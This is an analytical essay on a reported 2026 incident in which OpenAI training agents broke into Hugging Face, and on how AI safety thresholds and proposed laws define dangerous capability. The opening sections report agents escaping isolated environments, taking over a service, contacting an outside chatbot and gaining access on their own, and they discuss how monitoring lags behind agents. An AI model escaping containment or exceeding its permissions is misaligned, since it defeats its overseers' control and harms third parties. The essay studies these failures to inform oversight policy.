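On one reading, the incident has little to do with the nature of AI. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismissed talk of rogue machines as science fiction and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

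Much of the record supports him. The agents shared one set of login details, staff let a test continue after an alert, and the tests resumed two days after OpenAI had shut down a service that agents had taken over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals the company missed or did not act on. The remedies OpenAI has announced are also familiar, and none requires supervisors who can read as fast as the agents write. They are stricter isolation, fewer permissions, and several independent barriers where it had relied on one.

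OpenAI has also adopted something like a trading halt. Its monitoring is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In those 60 minutes, 1,200 agents writing 50 tokens a second would produce 216 million tokens, which would take one person about 900 days to read. Staff could therefore pause the work without being able to find out everything that had happened.

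An episode on 20 September tested these arrangements. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's account, which no court has yet examined. After OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped from its isolated environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents, though not necessarily successful attacks, and that it had made 27 of these cases public.

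If the account of 20 September is right, it supports both readings. Detection had improved greatly since July, and an automatic stop, which is ordinary engineering, would have closed the remaining gap. But the agent still escaped from an environment that OpenAI had just rebuilt to prevent escapes.

OpenAI has also changed its interpretation. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Better isolation limits what such models can reach during a test, but it does not remove their tendency to use these strategies. That tendency could matter more once a customer gives a model the access it needs for real work.

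Developers also have to search through a lot of text to find that tendency. Financiarul reports that AI companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set up and monitor them. People can watch the scores rise without seeing how the models achieve them.

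## Human comparisons in safety thresholds and law

OpenAI's rule that staff must respond to an alert within half an hour applies only after something has gone wrong. Companies and lawmakers also set thresholds in advance, which require a developer to add safeguards, ask for approval or stop if its system reaches a stated level. Many thresholds describe that level by comparing the system with people. An operator can run ten times as many copies of a model, or make each copy faster, without changing how skilled the model is. Whether a threshold covers such changes depends on its wording.

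### Comparison with a worker

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of several kinds of risk. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. One of the risks is AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the making of better models.

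A model reaches High for self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their work in 2024. The fixed year matters because researchers now use AI in much of their work, so each new model might add little to their current output even if the total gain since 2024 were very large.

This wording specifies how good the assistant is and implies one per researcher. Because it refers to impact, a hundred weaker assistants per researcher might also qualify if together they were as useful as one good engineer. The next level is Critical, so a company whose researchers each direct five engineer-level assistants could be at the same level as one whose researchers each direct fifty.

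A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. One is to be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it is meant to give early warning. The other, a lagging indicator, is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and to sustain that pace for several months.

The leading indicator concerns skill, and its wording leaves open whether a thousand copies of an ordinary researcher could count as one superhuman agent. The lagging indicator measures the combined result of skill, speed and number, but it comes late. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to be sure would already have built three new generations.

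*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both indicators are too permissive, and that they are impossible to measure because OpenAI does not define a "generational improvement" or say how long "several months" is. It adds that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report published with the model) that no outside evaluator had tested. It proposes instead a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues on political grounds for a line that models have not yet reached, because people will accept it more easily than a demand to stop today.

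Two months is about 330 working hours, roughly twenty times the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Evaluators would need to know how long people take to complete tasks even longer than two months. The proposal would define a threshold that is currently undefined, but nobody can yet measure whether a system meets it. The threshold would also still apply to the skill of one system, regardless of how many copies its operator ran.

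OpenAI also uses a human comparison in its research goals, defining an "automated research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that it has reached this goal by its own measurements. The job title understates the standard, since a real intern might need weeks for the same tasks. When chief executive Sam Altman announced the goal in October 2025, he said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, which gives a better idea of its possible effect than the word "intern" does.

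### Comparison with the pace of human work

Anthropic's main test for automated AI research is whether the pace of its AI development has doubled and stayed doubled. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company concludes that this has not happened. An earlier version of its safety policy, from 2025, also set a threshold for systems able to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely.

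The 2025 policy also quantified what doubling the pace would mean. It used effective training compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, and estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, giving 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold in a year.

Under Amdahl's law, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration is much harder to reach than a doubling. If AI systems do 80% of a company's research work, the pace of research doubles once they do that work 2.7 times as fast as people did. However fast the systems are, the pace cannot rise fivefold unless they do more than 80% of the work. A company using OpenAI's lagging indicator could therefore automate most of its research without reaching the threshold.

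Measuring such an effect is difficult because a company's pace also depends on how many chips it buys and whom it hires. He and colleagues could estimate the effect of AI tools at one software company by comparing developers who had started using them with coworkers who had not. Anthropic can't make a similar comparison for the company as a whole, because there is no otherwise identical company that works without AI.

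A test of research pace also covers only one danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without making anyone's research faster.

### Comparison with everyone

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter called the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand.

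"All humans" could mean each person individually or humanity working together. A million copies of a competent professional would not qualify in the first sense, because no copy would outperform the best person at anything. They might qualify in the second, but only if they counted as one system and outperformed existing institutions.

In September 2026, Senator Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed writing such a ban into law. Their summary from early that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition had changed by 23 September, when they presented the bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version covering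 AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

This is a large change for the argument about human-level machines. A system that equalled competent people at many kinds of work but surpassed them at few would have been illegal under the first wording, whereas the second would allow it unless it met the other half of the definition.

That other half covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It requires no particular level of intelligence, so a very large number of human-level copies could in principle qualify. But a regulator could not test for this ability directly, because the same model might be unable to disempower humanity when it runs on one server and much more dangerous as ten million copies with money and access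 to weapons. The regulator would have to examine how people use the model as well as the model itself.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Existing models have made false statements to people in experiments, so if "deceive" is read broadly, the bill could ban many of the models now on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, which suggests he intends a narrower reading.

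The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The sponsors therefore use human ability to define the permanent ban, but computing power to define the pause.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but the bill's prospects are still poor. If it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new majorities at 259 or more to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, both well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation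 In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties in measures from compulsory kill switches to superintelligence bans, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### "Super intelligence" as an official term

The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general. He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that official documents would use "super" instead.

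He put this into effect on 29 September with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the stated reason is that today's leading systems go well beyond what people imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence". Even if that is true, exceeding old expectations does not show that the systems surpass people.

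Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that "super intelligence" for now has the meaning that an existing statute gives "artificial intelligence": machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films can meet this definition and so count as super intelligence in US government usage, though it is far from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

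The order also required the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition within 60 days, by late November 2026, and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. The order does not specify whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress can change the statute. Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that rely on the current one. A definition that required a system to surpass people, for example, could exclude most of the software those laws now cover.

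In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. It describes the name change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

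On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the accord's title, its commitments concern every company "training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, regardless of how those models compare with people. Arnold & Porter's description of the commitments mentions no definition of super intelligence, and the long extracts in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* contain none.

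The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- monitoring of models' abilities and behaviour, including controls to stop them from hacking
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no single testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The lack of a definition of superintelligence therefore does little harm to the accord itself, because companies can audit their controls without deciding whether a model is superintelligent.

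Confusion about what "superintelligence" means does more harm outside legislation. A voter who hears one politician promise to encourage superintelligence and another promise to ban it may think they disagree about the same thing, even if they define the term differently. Sanders and Casar avoid this by writing their own definition into their bill, but a headline usually has no room for one.

### Training compute

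The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold based on training compute rather than on a comparison with humans. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

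Training compute is useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. It is less useful as a measure of danger because training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Models can also gain ability after training, through longer reasoning or better surrounding software. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of already used about fifty times the threshold amount of compute.

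The presumption also does not depend on how many copies of a model an operator runs. If a model needs as much computation per token as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, 10^25 FLOP could run between 11,000 and 63,000 copies for a year, each writing 50 tokens a second.

The Act has other criteria that partly make up for this. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It may consider the model's autonomy, how well it scales, the tools it can use and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Of these rules, this one comes closest to counting copies, although one business may run a single chatbot and another a thousand agents.

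### The same model on ten times the hardware

Suppose AI systems do 60% of a company's research work, three times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, research overall goes 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI. The company then buys enough chips to run ten times as many copies of the same model and changes nothing else.

If the copies divided the work perfectly, they would do their share 30 times as fast as people, and research overall would go 2.4 times as fast as with people alone. Teams of agents rarely divide work that well. But even if ten times as many copies only doubled the speed of the AI's share, from three times human speed to six, the overall pace would reach 2 times that of people alone. If that lasted, the company would cross a threshold like Anthropic's without any change to the model's weights. No number of copies could reach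 OpenAI's fivefold pace, because the part that people do limits the overall speedup to 2.5 times.

| Threshold | Would ten times the hardware be enough to cross it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | No, unless extra attempts at each task count |
| OpenAI's High level, an assistant for every researcher | Possibly, because it refers to impact |
| OpenAI's Critical level, a superhuman researcher | No, if one copy has to qualify alone |
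| OpenAI's Critical level, five times the 2024 pace | Not in this example |
| Anthropic's doubled pace | Yes, if the doubling lasts |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No, if each copy counts separately |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, better than people in most domains | No, if each copy counts separately |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, able to disempower humanity | Possibly, but nobody has a test for it |
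| EU presumption of systemic risk | No |

Whether a model matches a research intern depends on how the company tests it. If a program can recognise a successful attempt, a company with spare chips could let the model try each task ten times instead of once and report a large improvement, even though the model itself had not changed. Evaluators therefore need to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget before they compare a system with people.

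The example also leaves out the research the new chips could support directly. If the company used some of them to run its experiments sooner, people would spend less time waiting, and the total gain could exceed 2.5. It would then be hard to say whether AI systems or ordinary extra hardware had doubled the pace.

### Yardsticks other than people

Some developers set thresholds by naming a dangerous ability and testing for it. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at everything else can reach such a threshold, but a comparison with people across most domains would miss it. These thresholds don't cover abilities that nobody thought to test, and the results depend on the tools and number of attempts testers allow.

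The wording also needs interpretation, as became clear after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports one expert's view that if the attack did not reach Critical, OpenAI needs to explain much more about how the threshold works. A company can interpret a word such as "many" to mean more systems than its model has broken into.

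Tests of dangerous abilities often measure how much a model helps people, regardless of how its intelligence compares with theirs. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training. Researchers can study this by giving some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing their results.

Limits on access apply regardless of a system's skill. A company could require a new review before any agent gains access to the internet, to payments or to the machines that run its own tests. The accord's commitment to stop models from hacking is partly a limit on access. A review of permissions would miss access that agents obtain for themselves, as they did at OpenAI. It would also reveal little about how much harm a system could do with the access it has.

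Counting copies would fill a gap in most of the thresholds in the table. An operator knows how many chips it uses and how many tokens its models write, so it could report both. But a rule based on numbers alone would rank a million copies translating menus above a hundred looking for flaws in a power grid, even though the hundred are more worrying. The rule would also have to state whether a copy running at ten times the usual speed counts as one or ten. Nobody has a complete count of the copies of models with published weights.

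A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March would set a cruder limit of this kind by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This would slow the growth in the number of copies of AI models without anyone having to measure intelligence. It would not affect existing data centres or those abroad, and operators could still run more copies on the same chips as models became more efficient.

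Incidents are another possible trigger. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials due to report on AI risks within 120 days, may examine whether developers should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such reports would cover what systems had done, whether one clever copy or a thousand ordinary ones had done it, but they would come too late to prevent the first serious incident.

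These measures could work together. A regulator might let a company run any number of copies that had failed a test of hacking ability, but require a review before more than a hundred copies that had passed could share an internet connection. The limit of a hundred would be arbitrary at first, as 10^25 was.

Developers and lawmakers also have good reasons to keep human comparisons. Most people have some idea of what a mid-career engineer can do, and a manager can ask what would happen if she hired a thousand of them. Few people could say what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do, and the answer changes every year. Researchers also have plenty of data on human work, such as wages, exam results and the time people take to finish a task, but no comparable records of the effects of a given amount of computing power.

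Those data will become harder to update. OpenAI could choose 2024 as its baseline because its researchers still did most of their work themselves that year. As more professions come to rely on AI, evaluators will find fewer people who can show how long a task takes without it, and will have to use older measurements or pay people to work without the AI they normally use.
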